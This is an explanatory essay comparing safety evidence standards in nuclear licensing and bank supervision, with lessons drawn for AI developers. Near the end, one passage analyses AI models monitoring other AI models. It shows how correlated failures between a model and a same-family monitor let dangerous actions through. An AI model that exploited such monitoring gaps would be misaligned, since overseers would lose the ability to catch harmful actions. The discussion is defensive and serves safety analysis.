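The evidence also left room for error. Even if the saprolite were only a fourteenth of its estimated age, it would still show that the fault had not moved in the past 35,000 years. The margin was smaller for repeated movement because the cutoff was 500,000 years, so the older dates mattered more. One geologist who testified for the plant's opponents doubted the saprolite studies, but he relied on work in Vermont, which has no saprolite.

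The opponents also argued that the company should have used instruments to prove that the fault was not causing earthquakes. The court called this unreasonable at such a quiet site, because proving anything would take many years of recordings. The rule of three supports the court's reasoning, since three years without an earthquake would show only that earthquakes happen less than about once a year, while the saprolite held a record of half a million years.

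The opponents also worried that the plant's new artificial lake, Lake Anna, might reactivate the fault. Investigators studied all twelve documented cases in which a reservoir had set off earthquakes. In each, the earthquakes began within a year of filling, and Lake Anna had already gone three years without any. The United States alone had 28,000 reservoirs that had caused no trouble. A separate theoretical analysis put the risk at "vanishingly small". The company still had to install a network of sensors in case conditions changed.

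The company's own statements about the fault were not very reliable. In a separate proceeding, the licensing board found that several were false and fined the company $60,000, which it contested. But government scientists had carried out much of the investigation and evaluated the data themselves.

### How sure the NRC must be

The court rejected the North Anna opponents' argument that reasonable assurance meant proof beyond a reasonable doubt. It thought a requirement that strict would appear clearly in the regulations, and that the phrase "without undue risk" allowed for some risk. It also thought the opponents' standard was too heavy a burden given the limited precision of seismic studies. The Supreme Court gave a similar reason in *Addington* three years later, when it declined to demand more certainty than psychiatry could provide.

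The court did not say what the right standard was. The licensing board had equated reasonable assurance with "a clear preponderance of the evidence", which sounds like more than 51 percent but has no agreed number. An agency appeal board declined to choose a standard because it thought the evidence about the saprolite would satisfy any of them. The court agreed and added that this evidence had proved the point even beyond a reasonable doubt. Because the evidence was so strong, the case gives little guidance on how much weaker it could have been and still met the standard.

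A year earlier, the same court, the D.C. Circuit, had considered a less clear-cut record in *Citizens for Safe Power, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The case concerned Maine Yankee, a finished plant whose opponents agreed that it met every regulation. They argued that the agency still had to decide separately whether the remaining risk was acceptable. That risk seemed small, since someone who spent a year at the edge of the site would receive about as much radiation as on a return flight between New York and Los Angeles. But both sides agreed that nobody had shown whether doses within the legal limits were harmful.

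The court upheld the licence, holding that the Act does not require "absolute or perfect assurances". If a plant complies with the safety regulations, the agency may normally find reasonable assurance without reconsidering the risks it weighed when it wrote those regulations. Compliance does not guarantee a licence, because opponents can still try to show that a particular plant poses a special risk. In practice, this splits the burden of proof between the company, which must prove that it follows the rules, and its opponents, who must then produce evidence that the rules are not enough for that plant.

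The law review note *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* (1980) argued that the NRC's handling of safety issues common to many plants made a finding of reasonable assurance practically impossible for opponents to rebut. The NRC had identified more than a hundred such issues. It could generally keep one out of a licensing hearing by treating it as "generic", and its staff could approve an application on the expectation that research would find a solution. The note's claim seems somewhat overstated, since evidence about a particular plant remained admissible, although such evidence is expensive.

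Chief Judge David Bazelon raised the same concern about cost in a separate opinion on Maine Yankee. He also described a risk that compliance with the rules cannot address, namely that "present scientific understanding is itself terribly wrong". Scientists might have missed a whole category of harm, or underestimated a known one by orders of magnitude. He did not think this risk justified refusing the licence, but he wanted people to be able to seek a suspension easily if new evidence appeared. His worry applies at least as strongly to AI, where researchers have had much less time to discover what they have missed.

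### How safe the plant must be

At North Anna, the level of safety ("adequate protection") and the regulator's confidence in it ("reasonable assurance") depended on different things. The company designed the first two reactors to withstand an earthquake of intensity VII, strong enough to bring down chimneys. Designing them for intensity VIII would have made the plant safer without revealing more about the fault, whereas dating the fault by a fourth method would only have made the board more certain about it.

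Extra precautions can partly make up for limited knowledge. The siting regulations called for a plant's isolation and engineered safeguards to reflect "the lack of certainty that only experience can provide". Similarly, an AI developer that cannot tell whether its model has a dangerous capability might add the safeguards it would use if the model did.

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit considered whether cost may affect the level of safety. The NRC had adopted a rule about backfits, which are changes it orders at plants it has already licensed. The rule generally required the safety benefit of a backfit to justify its cost. The court threw out the rule because the NRC intended to consider cost even when revising what counts as adequate protection.

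The court read the Act as creating two tiers of safety regulation. The NRC must define adequate protection and enforce it regardless of cost. It may also choose to require further safety measures, and in deciding whether to do so it may weigh costs against benefits. Suppose engineers discover that a common type of valve fails more often than they had thought. If the plants no longer protect the public adequately, the NRC must order a fix at any price. If the plants are still adequately safe, it can consider whether a better valve is worth the money.

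The court also said that adequate protection does not mean zero risk, but that the need for electricity cannot justify accepting less than adequate protection. It relied on the agency's own reasoning in its Maine Yankee decision that a plant "is no safer because it is needed". The region's need for power had counted in that plant's favour only under a separate environmental law.

Judge Stephen Williams refused to join the ruling on the first tier. He called it dictum, meaning that the court did not need it to decide the case, because the NRC was not defending the use of cost there. He also thought cost should affect what level of protection is adequate if an energy shortage were so severe that it killed more people than a costly safety measure would save. In 1988 the NRC issued a clearer rule that excludes cost from the first tier. The same court upheld it, as ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists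 v. NRC* (1989) records.

### The dispute since 2025

Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), which President Donald Trump signed in May, directs the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. According to the order, companies completed 133 reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. The order attributes this decline to the NRC guarding against "the most remote risks" while ignoring the harm from other energy sources, such as air pollution.

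In the threshold D / (D + B), B is the benefit lost by blocking a safe plant, and the reformers think the NRC has underestimated it. Under the 1987 ruling, B can influence the second tier but not the first, so a requirement's tier determines whether B can be considered.

The best example is the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as is reasonably achievable", or ALARA, even when it is already within legal limits. The principle is based on the assumption that every dose of radiation does harm in proportion to its size. The executive order calls that assumption unscientific. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA. It had guided American practice for 50 years and been adopted around the world, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (ABC News, 2026).

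The NRC concluded that keeping ALARA as a separate requirement can add cost "without a measurable safety benefit", according to ANS's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said that designers of new reactors faced a moving target because they could not tell how much shielding would count as reasonable. The agency maintains that its proposal preserves "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement*. That claim is easiest to defend if ALARA belongs to the second tier.

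Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, in a critique for the AI Now Institute, object that policymakers are discarding ALARA and the assumption behind it without evidence or a tested replacement. They also expect political pressure to skew how costs and benefits are weighed. The two sides are partly arguing about who has the burden of proof, because any harm from very low doses, and so any benefit from reducing them, would be hard to detect.

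Other reforms affect how sure the NRC will be that a reactor is safe. The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to make a final decision on a new reactor. It cuts the expert advisory committee to the legal minimum and requires the NRC to focus its safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". It also calls for a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department has already tested. The NRC proposed one in April 2026, under which reviewers would look only at risks that the earlier tests did not cover.

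The reformers reasonably argue that repeating good tests wastes time, but how much an earlier test proves depends on how closely it matched commercial use. Running a prototype for a few months reveals little about how a plant will perform over decades. A deadline does not formally lower the standard, since the NRC can still refuse an application if the evidence falls short, but Guerra and Khlaaf worry that regulators will come under pressure to approve novel designs on unrealistic schedules. Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear power's new rule book*, point out that advanced reactors have little operating experience and differ so much from existing plants that the older plants' good record does not carry over.

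By September 2026 the NRC had nearly finished proposing the new rules, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. The order called for final versions by late November. It cannot change the Atomic Energy Act, and it instructs officials to act consistently with existing law.

Congress may have changed more by requiring the NRC, in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, to regulate in an "efficient" manner. Joslin and colleagues expect courts to read this as a demand for cost-benefit analysis, which could make extra safety margins harder to justify. They add that judges will decide the question for themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts need not defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court's decision does not obviously weaken the 1987 ruling, because the court in that case found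 the Atomic Energy Act clear and did not rely on deference. A company that wants cost to count in the first tier would do better to start with Williams's argument that the 1987 ruling on that point was only dictum.

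## Reactor calculations and software: evidence when a real accident cannot be staged

At North Anna, geologists could examine the ground for signs of past movement. Most severe reactor accidents have left no such evidence, and nobody will cut the main pipe of a working plant as a test. A company must instead calculate how its reactor would behave and show that the calculation is credible. The software that shuts a reactor down in an emergency is even harder to assess, because engineers have no agreed way to calculate how often a program will fail.

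### The dispute over emergency cooling

Most power reactors use water to carry heat away from the fuel. If a large pipe breaks, much of the water turns to steam and escapes. Engineers call this a loss-of-coolant accident. The nuclear chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. The fuel sits inside thin metal tubes called cladding. If the cladding gets hot enough, it reacts with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat and leaves the metal brittle. Emergency pumps are supposed to flood the core with water before that happens.

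In early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model reactor with an electrically heated core. They let the water escape and injected the emergency coolant, but steam pressure held it back, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model was too unlike a power reactor to prove that real cooling systems would fail, but the result surprised the researchers and cast doubt on the calculations that licensing relied on.

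The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards repeated its view in *Report on Water Reactor Safety Research* (1972) that more work was needed on cooling systems and on codes, the computer programs that simulate an accident. By then the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had opened a public hearing on the question, which ran from January 1972 to July 1973. The participants were the AEC's staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of eighteen electricity companies, and an alliance of sixty citizens' groups (Ford and Kendall, 1974). The critics had reason to ask who had produced the evidence. *NRC Cherry-Picking in the Post-Fukushima Era* (Leyse, 2018) points out that in the late 1960s the AEC had paid Westinghouse and General Electric to test the emergency cooling of reactors they designed themselves.

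The AEC announced new rules in December 1973, and an amended version is still in force as *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.46). A company must calculate what would happen after pipe breaks of different sizes and locations, up to a complete break of the largest pipe with water pouring from both ends. In the worst case, the cladding may get no hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), and steam may oxidise no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point. This reaction may produce no more than 1 percent of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must last as long as necessary.

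Regulators use these limits as a proxy for whether the fuel holds together, so a company could calculate the temperature perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion if the limit is wrong. Researchers later found new ways in which cladding becomes brittle during an accident, and NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria* proposed revising the limits to reflect them. As of July 2026, the regulation still contained the old numbers.

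### Pessimism or a best estimate

The original rule dealt with uncertainty by requiring companies to use pessimistic calculations. Appendix K to the NRC's reactor regulations lists the assumptions they must use, such as adding 20 percent to a standard estimate of the heat from radioactive decay. If the calculated cladding temperature stays below 2,200°F under these assumptions, the temperature in a real accident should too. This method is attractive because nobody has to know exactly how far off the calculation is, as long as it overestimates the temperature.

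That can be hard to establish. Pál and Makai (2002) warn in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* that two assumptions may each be pessimistic alone but not when combined. Suppose an engineer exaggerates how fast water leaves through the break. The core dries out sooner, which looks pessimistic, but the pressure also falls sooner, which lets emergency water in earlier.

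By 1988, years of research had shown that real temperatures would be much lower than those calculated under Appendix K. The NRC therefore allowed a second method (Federal Register, 1988). A company may use a best estimate, meaning the most realistic calculation it can make, if it compares the calculation with experiments and works out how uncertain the result is. It must then show a "high level of probability" that the plant would stay within the limits. The NRC accepts 95 percent, though it admits that the calculations are too complex for a fully rigorous probability.

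One commenter objected that the change was only about saving money and that there was nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC replied that safety factors are there to cover uncertainty and may shrink as the uncertainty does. It also thought that unrealistic calculations could lead to worse equipment and operating procedures. The reply is persuasive if the research has reduced the uncertainty, and the NRC could point to a large body of experiments on reactor cooling.

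The NRC did not make anyone switch, and it tolerated a known error in some of the older models. A formula that several companies used overstated, under certain conditions, how well the coolant removes heat from the fuel, which could make a reactor look safer than it was. The NRC let companies keep the formula in models it had already approved because comparisons with its own codes showed that the models were still pessimistic overall. A company would lose this permission if it changed its model and the change lowered the calculated temperature by 50°F or more.

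The rules for reporting errors are stricter. Suppose a company finds one mistake that made its calculated temperature 40°F too high and another that made it 40°F too low. The two errors cancel out in the result, but under the regulation the company must add their sizes. The total of 80°F exceeds the 50°F threshold, so the company must report the errors within 30 days. Industry commenters had asked to report only errors that made a plant look safer than it was. The NRC refused because a large error in either direction raises doubts about the whole model. An AI developer that finds a bug in its evaluations could reasonably follow the same rule.

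### Checking a calculation against experiments

Engineers validate a cooling code in stages. Experts first list the physical processes in the accident, such as how fast water leaves the break or how much of the emergency coolant misses the core, and rank them by their effect on the fuel's temperature. The ranking determines which processes get the most testing. One weakness of this method is that the list omits any process nobody thought of.

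Tests of individual parts come next. The experiments by Westinghouse and General Electric, which measured how well water cools hot, full-length fuel rods, were of this kind. Such tests isolate one process, which makes it easier to tell whether the code models it correctly, but they can't show how the processes interact.

For that, engineers build a small version of the whole system. The best-known was the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) facility in Idaho, which had a real nuclear core that produced 50 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 in a typical commercial reactor. Its designers scaled the water volumes and flow areas by roughly the same ratio where they could, according to *LOFT/L3-, Loss of Fluid Test, 7. NRC L3 Small Break LOCA Experiment*. They could not scale everything at once. A vessel of the same shape with a sixtieth of the volume has about four times as much wall area for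 each litre of water, so heat stored in the metal matters more than in a full-sized plant.

The LOFT team ran six large-break experiments without nuclear heat and five with it. In two of the nuclear experiments, water unexpectedly rewet the hot cladding early in the accident and kept the temperature down. *Analysis of LOFT loss-of-coolant experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* found that existing models had predicted the fuel temperatures "only conservatively", meaning too high. Overestimates are reassuring about safety, but they make the models poorly suited to best estimates. The analysis concluded that the same rewetting would probably happen in a large commercial reactor.

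Different groups also calculated the same experiments to compare their codes. EG&G Idaho's *Supplement to Quick Look Report (QLR) L2-3* (1979) gives the participants' best-estimate and pessimistic calculations for one of the two tests. A comparison is most informative if the analysts make their predictions before they see the measurements, because someone who knows the answer can adjust a code's many settings until the code produces it.

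In these comparisons, codes usually predicted some quantities better than others. In a later test of a small break, eleven groups using seven codes mostly got the pressure right but did poorly on the rate at which water left the break. *Thermal Hydraulics of LOFT Large Break Experiments and its Simulations with DRUFAN-02* reports good agreement between another code and the measured pressure, flow and density, but differences in cladding temperature, the quantity with a legal limit. Calling a code "validated" therefore makes little sense without saying for which quantity.

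The last stage is to state the range of conditions over which the code has performed well. Extrapolating from a small test facility to a full-sized reactor is the hardest part to justify. When the NRC changed its rule in 1988, a critic complained that full-scale data on coolant bypassing the core were not yet available. The agency answered that a single full-scale test had shown more margin than the small tests suggested, and that companies had to account for the remaining uncertainty in any case. If a company causes an error by applying its model outside the range for which the NRC reviewed it, the company must report that error like any other.

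Validation also involves running an independent analysis with a different method from the company's. The NRC said it had learned from twenty years of experience that this was the best way to review a company's method.

### Why 59 runs are enough

A best estimate still needs a number for its uncertainty. The code may depend on dozens of inputs that nobody knows exactly, such as how well the fuel conducts heat or how much power the hottest rod produces. Wilks' method is one popular way to deal with them. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) credits the German nuclear safety institute GRS with bringing it to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s.

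Analysts give each uncertain input a range and a probability distribution. They then pick a random value for every input, run the code, and record the highest cladding temperature. They do this 59 times, with new values each time. If the highest temperature from all 59 runs is below 2,200°F, they can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of all possible runs would also stay below it.

The proof is short. Let T be the temperature that 95 percent of possible runs stay below. Any single run has a 0.95 chance of landing below T, so the chance that all N runs do is 0.95ᴺ. If even one run lands above T, the worst result is an upper bound on T. The confidence in that bound is

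1 − 0.95ᴺ.

The confidence is 94.9 percent for N = 58 and 95.2 percent for N = 59, so engineers use 59. Covering 99 percent of outcomes with the same confidence takes 299 runs. This is the rule of three applied to simulated accidents instead of patients. The number of uncertain inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so a code with a hundred of them needs no more runs than a code with two.

However, the 95 percent figure describes only the code's outputs, which may differ from what happens in the reactor. If the code always underestimates the temperature by 100°F, a worst result of 2,150°F across the 59 runs would correspond to a real temperature of 2,250°F. Wilks' method also assumes that the analysts chose the right distributions for the inputs. If they left out an important input or made its range too narrow, more runs will not help. The method therefore depends on experiments to validate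 both the code and the input distributions.

Another difficulty is that the regulation sets several limits at once. If 5 percent of runs exceed the temperature limit and a different 5 percent exceed the oxidation limit, 10 percent exceed at least one limit. Pál and Makai therefore recommend testing related outputs together, for instance by counting a run as a success only if it meets every limit.

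Pál and Makai raised a further objection in a second paper, *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* (2005). They simulated an output whose true 95 percent point was 27.7, and their first set of 58 runs had a maximum of about 45. They repeated the exercise 1,000 times, and 224 of the new sets had a higher maximum, the largest being 132. The method worked as intended, since 949 of the 1,000 maxima were above the true value, but two honest teams could still report very different results for the same plant.

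The maximum also tends to be too high. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that the maximum overstated the 95 percent point by about 41 percent for one standard distribution. This can penalise safe plants. In Pál and Makai's example, about 0.9 percent of outcomes exceed 40. If 40 were the legal limit, the plant would easily meet the 95 percent criterion, but about 40 percent of 59-run analyses would include at least one result over the limit.

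A company in that position would be tempted to run the analysis again. If a plant is on the borderline, with 5 percent of outcomes over the limit, it has about a 5 percent chance of passing one analysis but a 39 percent chance of passing at least one of ten. The company therefore has to fix the number of runs in advance, for the same reason that a drug trial needs a protocol.

### How likely is the accident?

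The standard is less lax than it may sound, because it lets 5 percent of outcomes exceed the limit only among cases where the pipe has already broken. The NRC considered a large break so unlikely that the choice between pessimistic and best-estimate methods had little effect on the risk to the public.

In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the events that could start an accident, trace what happens if each safety system works or fails, and multiply the starting event's frequency by the probabilities along each path. Suppose a large pipe break happens once in 100,000 years of operation and emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 1,000. Together they would damage the core once in 100 million years. Adding up the frequencies of all the paths that damage the core gives the core damage frequency. The large early release frequency is how often accidents would let a lot of radioactive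 material escape early.

The multiplication assumes that the failures are unrelated. If 1 in 100 breaks came from an earthquake that also disabled the pumps, the path in the example would be about eleven times as likely. The total also leaves out any accident that nobody thought to list. The NRC uses these assessments mostly to supplement other evidence. In 2026 it proposed letting plant owners use them to show that a modification adds too little risk to need the agency's approval, but only if the plant also keeps its safety margins and layers of protection.

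An AI developer can use the 95 percent figure only if the event it guards against is rare, as the pipe break is. If people try to misuse a model thousands of times a day, safeguards that fail in 5 percent of attempts will fail every day.

### What counts as proof for a new design

Decades of experiments support the computer codes used for older water-cooled reactors, but a reactor cooled by gas or molten salt may have very few such experiments. Under 10 CFR 50.43(e), the developer of a design with new kinds of safety features can either test a prototype or combine analysis, experiments and operating experience. The second option requires enough data to check the codes over the conditions that matter, and the developer must also consider how the safety features affect one another.

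Developers have had another option since 29 April 2026, when the NRC's new Part 53 came into force. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* explains that Part 53 replaces design rules written for water-cooled plants with safety results that any design must achieve. A developer must look for possible failures with a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic method, or both. The law firm notes that using another method may suit developers who don't yet have the operating data for a mature risk assessment.

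Part 53 still requires physical evidence. Developers must use a combination of analyses, test programmes, prototypes and operating experience to show that safety features work. The rule's flexibility is mostly in how they organise the argument.

The NRC has since widened what can count as that evidence. A rule it proposed in April 2026 and made final in October lets a developer cite an earlier authorisation by the Energy Department or the War Department (the renamed Defense Department) to show that a reactor design's safety features work. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the developer must still identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The developer must therefore show that the old evidence applies to the new plant, much as a drug company must link a new dose to its earlier trials. Headwaters Wire's *NRC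 issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026) reports that the NRC followed with guidance, effective 23 November, that maps some of its basic requirements for these applicants.

At the same time, fewer questions will go to outside experts. The advisory committee had pressed for better cooling research in 1972. A rule announced in November focuses the committee on safety-significant issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

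The NRC is proposing a more radical change in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. A company could ask the agency to approve its programme for checking models. It could then change the models the programme covers without a new review each time, provided they pass the programme's checks. The NRC cites similar thinking at the FDA, which issued guidance on the credibility of computer models in 2023. It argues that developers of new designs often lack experimental data when they first apply for a licence, and should be able to update their methods as data come in.

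This would suit AI developers, who change their models far more often than reactor companies change their codes. But even a good checking process is limited by the available measurements. The NRC would require a programme tailored to each method rather than accept a general promise to test carefully, because the physics and the uncertainties differ so much between designs.

### Software that shares its mistakes

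A reactor's protection system monitors measurements such as pressure and temperature. If any of them goes out of range, it shuts the reactor down or starts the emergency pumps. Older systems used analogue electronics, but newer ones use software, which raises a problem that cooling codes do not.

Pumps wear out, and engineers can estimate their failure rate from the records of similar pumps. Software instead fails when a particular combination of inputs exposes a mistake that was there from the start, and nobody knows how many such mistakes remain or how often those inputs will occur. Engineers have proposed many ways to estimate the probability of such a failure, but none is as well accepted as the validated physics used to calculate reactor cooling. Testing alone is slow, because under the rule of three, showing high reliability takes many thousands of realistic simulated emergencies without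 a failure.

Duplication, the usual remedy for unreliable equipment, helps much less with software. Suppose a protection system has four channels, needs any two of them to work, and each fails 1 time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, at least three channels fail together about 4 times in a billion. Now suppose 1 percent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all four. The system then fails about 1 time in 100,000, or 2,500 times as often. If all four channels run the same program on much the same inputs, close to 100 percent of their software failures could be shared.

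The NRC responded by no longer relying on a failure rate. Its general design criteria already called for protection systems that have independent channels, are separate from the equipment that runs the plant day to day, and go into a safe state if they lose power or break. For software, reviewers also examine whether the developer wrote down each requirement, traced it to the code and to a test, and had independent people check the result. Good development makes mistakes less likely but does not rule them out.

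In 1993 the NRC's commissioners adopted a policy of assuming that the software would fail. For each accident in its safety analysis, the applicant must suppose that a shared fault has disabled the digital protection system. If the plant would then exceed the limits, the applicant needs a backup that performs either the same function or a different one that protects the plant. The backup must be unlikely to have the same fault, though it need not meet the full standard for safety equipment. Operators must also have displays and manual controls that do not depend on the protection software.

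The Oconee plant in South Carolina was an early test of the policy. Duke Energy applied in 2008 to replace the analogue protection systems of its three reactors with digital ones, and the NRC approved the change in January 2010. The design included separate automatic systems to start the high-pressure and low-pressure emergency pumps if the new software failed. A large pipe break can empty the reactor vessel in well under a minute, which leaves operators very little time to notice a software failure and start the pumps by hand.

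In 2023 the commissioners relaxed the policy. Applicants may now use risk assessments to argue for less backup, or for protective measures other than a different system, if the risk from a shared fault is low enough. This makes sense for minor functions, but a risk assessment needs an estimate of how likely the software is to fail, which the 1993 policy did not require.

Diversity between programs also has limits. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program independently, then tested the versions a million times. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their mistakes were unrelated, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Two different programs are still better than two copies of one, but multiplying their failure rates would understate the chance that both fail at once.

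### How much carries over to trained AI models

Unlike reactor companies, AI developers can test the actual product rather than a small-scale version or a simulation of it. But they have no physical laws to connect one test to the next. A cooling code that is accurate at two pressures will probably be accurate at a pressure in between, because water and heat obey the same laws there. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, warns that even thorough testing of a machine-learning system can miss defects that lie between the test cases.

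Wilks' method has the same weakness as the rule of three when it is applied to AI. If a developer draws 59 conversations at random from a model's real use and finds no serious failure, the result applies only to that mix of conversations, not to the ones people would choose in order to misuse the model. In a reactor, the uncertain inputs are properties of metal and water, and nobody chooses their values to make the code fail.

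Pessimistic assumptions transfer better to AI. A developer can remove a model's safeguards, give it expert help and see whether it can carry out a dangerous task. If the model still fails, the developer does not need to know exactly how well the safeguards work. As with Appendix K, this test is convincing only while there is plenty of margin. Once the model succeeds, the developer has to measure its safeguards.

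Careful development provides weaker evidence for AI than for ordinary software. In ordinary software, a reviewer can trace a requirement, such as shutting down at a certain pressure, to particular lines of code. A trained model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no programmer wrote, and the British study describes such systems as opaque and their malfunctions as "mysterious". The study mostly considers systems that stop learning before they are used, because a system that keeps learning may become unsafe after it has passed its tests.

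Diverse safeguards are useful, but their benefit is easy to overestimate because they can fail together. For example, developers often use one AI model to monitor another. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in 1 task in 1,000 and that its monitor misses 1 dangerous action in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through once in 100,000 tasks. If the monitor comes from the same family of models and misses half of the dangerous actions, one gets through every 2,000 tasks on average. A developer would have to measure this overlap on real failures, and there may be too few of them for a reliable estimate.

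The 1993 policy carries over to AI better than the rest of the nuclear approach. Under it, a developer would assume that the model fails and show what still prevents the harm. For example, the developer might show that an AI agent cannot transfer money unless a separate, simple program checks the amount, or that it has no network connection through which to attack anything. This argument does not require a failure rate for the model. It works best when the model has a narrow job and there is a safe action to fall back on, such as shutting down in the case of a reactor. When a general-purpose model gives someone dangerous instructions, the instructions alone may be enough to lead to harm, and there is no backup system to prevent it.

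## Bank supervision: unsafe or unsound practices and the checking of models

Drug companies and reactor owners must prove their case before they can start. A bank does this only once, to open. After that it can lend money and take most risks without permission, and a supervisor who wants it to stop has to show that something is wrong.

Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most of the others. The FDIC also insures deposits. When a bank fails, the FDIC repays customers up to $250,000 each from the Deposit Insurance Fund, which banks pay for.

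### Opening a bank

A bank's founders need a charter from the OCC or a state and, in nearly every case, deposit insurance from the FDIC. Federal law requires the FDIC to weigh seven factors before it grants insurance. They include the bank's capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors do), its earnings prospects, the character and fitness of its managers, and the risk to the insurance fund.

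A new bank has no record, so most of this evidence is a forecast. The founders submit a business plan with projected accounts for three years, and the FDIC examines the plan's assumptions and the founders' past careers. It also normally expects the bank to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of its assets for those three years, in case the forecast is wrong. The capital adds protection but does not reduce uncertainty about the risk, like a stronger building at North Anna.

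This is far weaker evidence than a clinical trial. The law can accept it partly because supervisors keep watching the bank and can step in later.

### Stopping a bank

Under 12 U.S.C. 1818, an agency may issue a cease-and-desist order against a bank that has engaged, is engaging or is about to engage in an "unsafe or unsound practice." To fine the bank on this ground, the agency must also show, for example, that the practice was reckless and caused more than a minimal loss. The FDIC can also end a bank's deposit insurance, which would put most banks out of business.

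If the bank contests an order, the agency must set out its charges and prove them at a hearing by a preponderance of the evidence, the same standard as in *Steadman*. For example, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which then supervised savings banks, had to prove in its 2010 case *In the Matter of Home Federal Savings Bank* that a Detroit bank had broken the law and engaged in unsafe practices.

The burden is lighter than it sounds because the head of the agency makes the final decision, and a court reviewing it applies the lenient substantial-evidence test. Much of the evidence also consists of examiners' opinions. In a 1986 case about a Florida bank, a federal appeals court held that judges should accept examiners' predictions about whether borrowers will repay unless they are unreasonable. The OCC stressed deference to examiners again in a 2014 decision.

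Examiners can also inspect a bank's books and question its staff without first proving anything. An AI regulator that had to prove a developer was at fault without similar access would probably lose most of its cases for lack of evidence.

The bank keeps operating while the case goes on. The main exception is a temporary order, which takes effect at once. An agency can issue one if the practice is likely to cause insolvency, drain the bank's assets or otherwise hurt depositors before the hearing ends. The bank then has ten days to ask a court to suspend the order.

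Supervisors can act without proving imprudence if a bank's capital falls too low. Federal law sets a series of capital ratios, and supervisors must generally close a bank within 90 days if it falls to the lowest level. This trigger is much easier to apply than the "unsafe or unsound" standard, but it works only if the measured capital reflects the bank's true condition.

### The Horne definition and Gulf Federal

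Congress never defined "unsafe or unsound". Before 1966, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board could deal with a badly run savings association only by expelling it from the federal system or taking it over. Both penalties were too harsh for ordinary mismanagement, so Congress let the Board issue cease-and-desist orders against unsafe or unsound practices. Some members worried that the phrase would give supervisors unlimited power.

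John Horne, the Board's chairman, answered with a memorandum that described an unsafe or unsound practice as one "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" whose possible consequences, if it continued, would be "abnormal risk or loss or damage" to the institution, its shareholders or the insurance funds. His examples included lending without regard to whether the borrower could repay, paying excessive dividends and keeping too little cash available. Because the definition covers abnormal risk, an agency does not have to show that a practice will probably cause harm.

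The Fifth Circuit's *Gulf Federal Savings and Loan Association v. Federal Home Loan Bank Board* (1981) limited the definition of an unsafe or unsound practice. Gulf Federal, a Louisiana lender, calculated interest as if a year had 360 days but charged it for 365. This method was legal and common in New Orleans, and it raised a rate of 8 percent to about 8.11 percent. But for more than three years, Gulf Federal's contracts specified a 365-day year. The difference came to about $22 in the first year on a $20,000 loan, and one of the more than 400 borrowers noticed it.

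The Board ordered Gulf Federal to repay the difference. It argued that the lender, by breaking its contracts, had exposed itself to repayment claims and a loss of public confidence. The court reversed the order, holding that a practice must have a "reasonably direct effect" on an institution's financial soundness. The possible repayments were minor, and the Board's order would have made a remote loss certain. The court also feared that the argument about public confidence would let the Board police anything customers might think unfair. It doubted that Gulf Federal had wronged anyone, since each contract stated the exact monthly payment.

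Later courts have mostly started from Horne's words but differed over how serious the danger must be. The D.C. Circuit referred in 1996 to practices that threaten a bank's financial integrity, and the Seventh Circuit in 2012 to abnormal risk to a bank's financial stability. The agencies generally preferred Horne's broader wording, which the OCC reaffirmed in its 2014 decision. Daniel Sufranski, in a comment letter to the FDIC, goes further and argues that a practice can be unsafe or unsound because it endangers the wider economy, even if the bank is in no danger.

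### The rule of August 2026

The OCC and the FDIC adopted their own definition in August 2026, and it came into force on 2 November. According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and meets at least one of these conditions:

- it has already materially harmed the bank's financial condition;
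- if continued, it is likely to do so;
- if continued, it is likely to present a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund.

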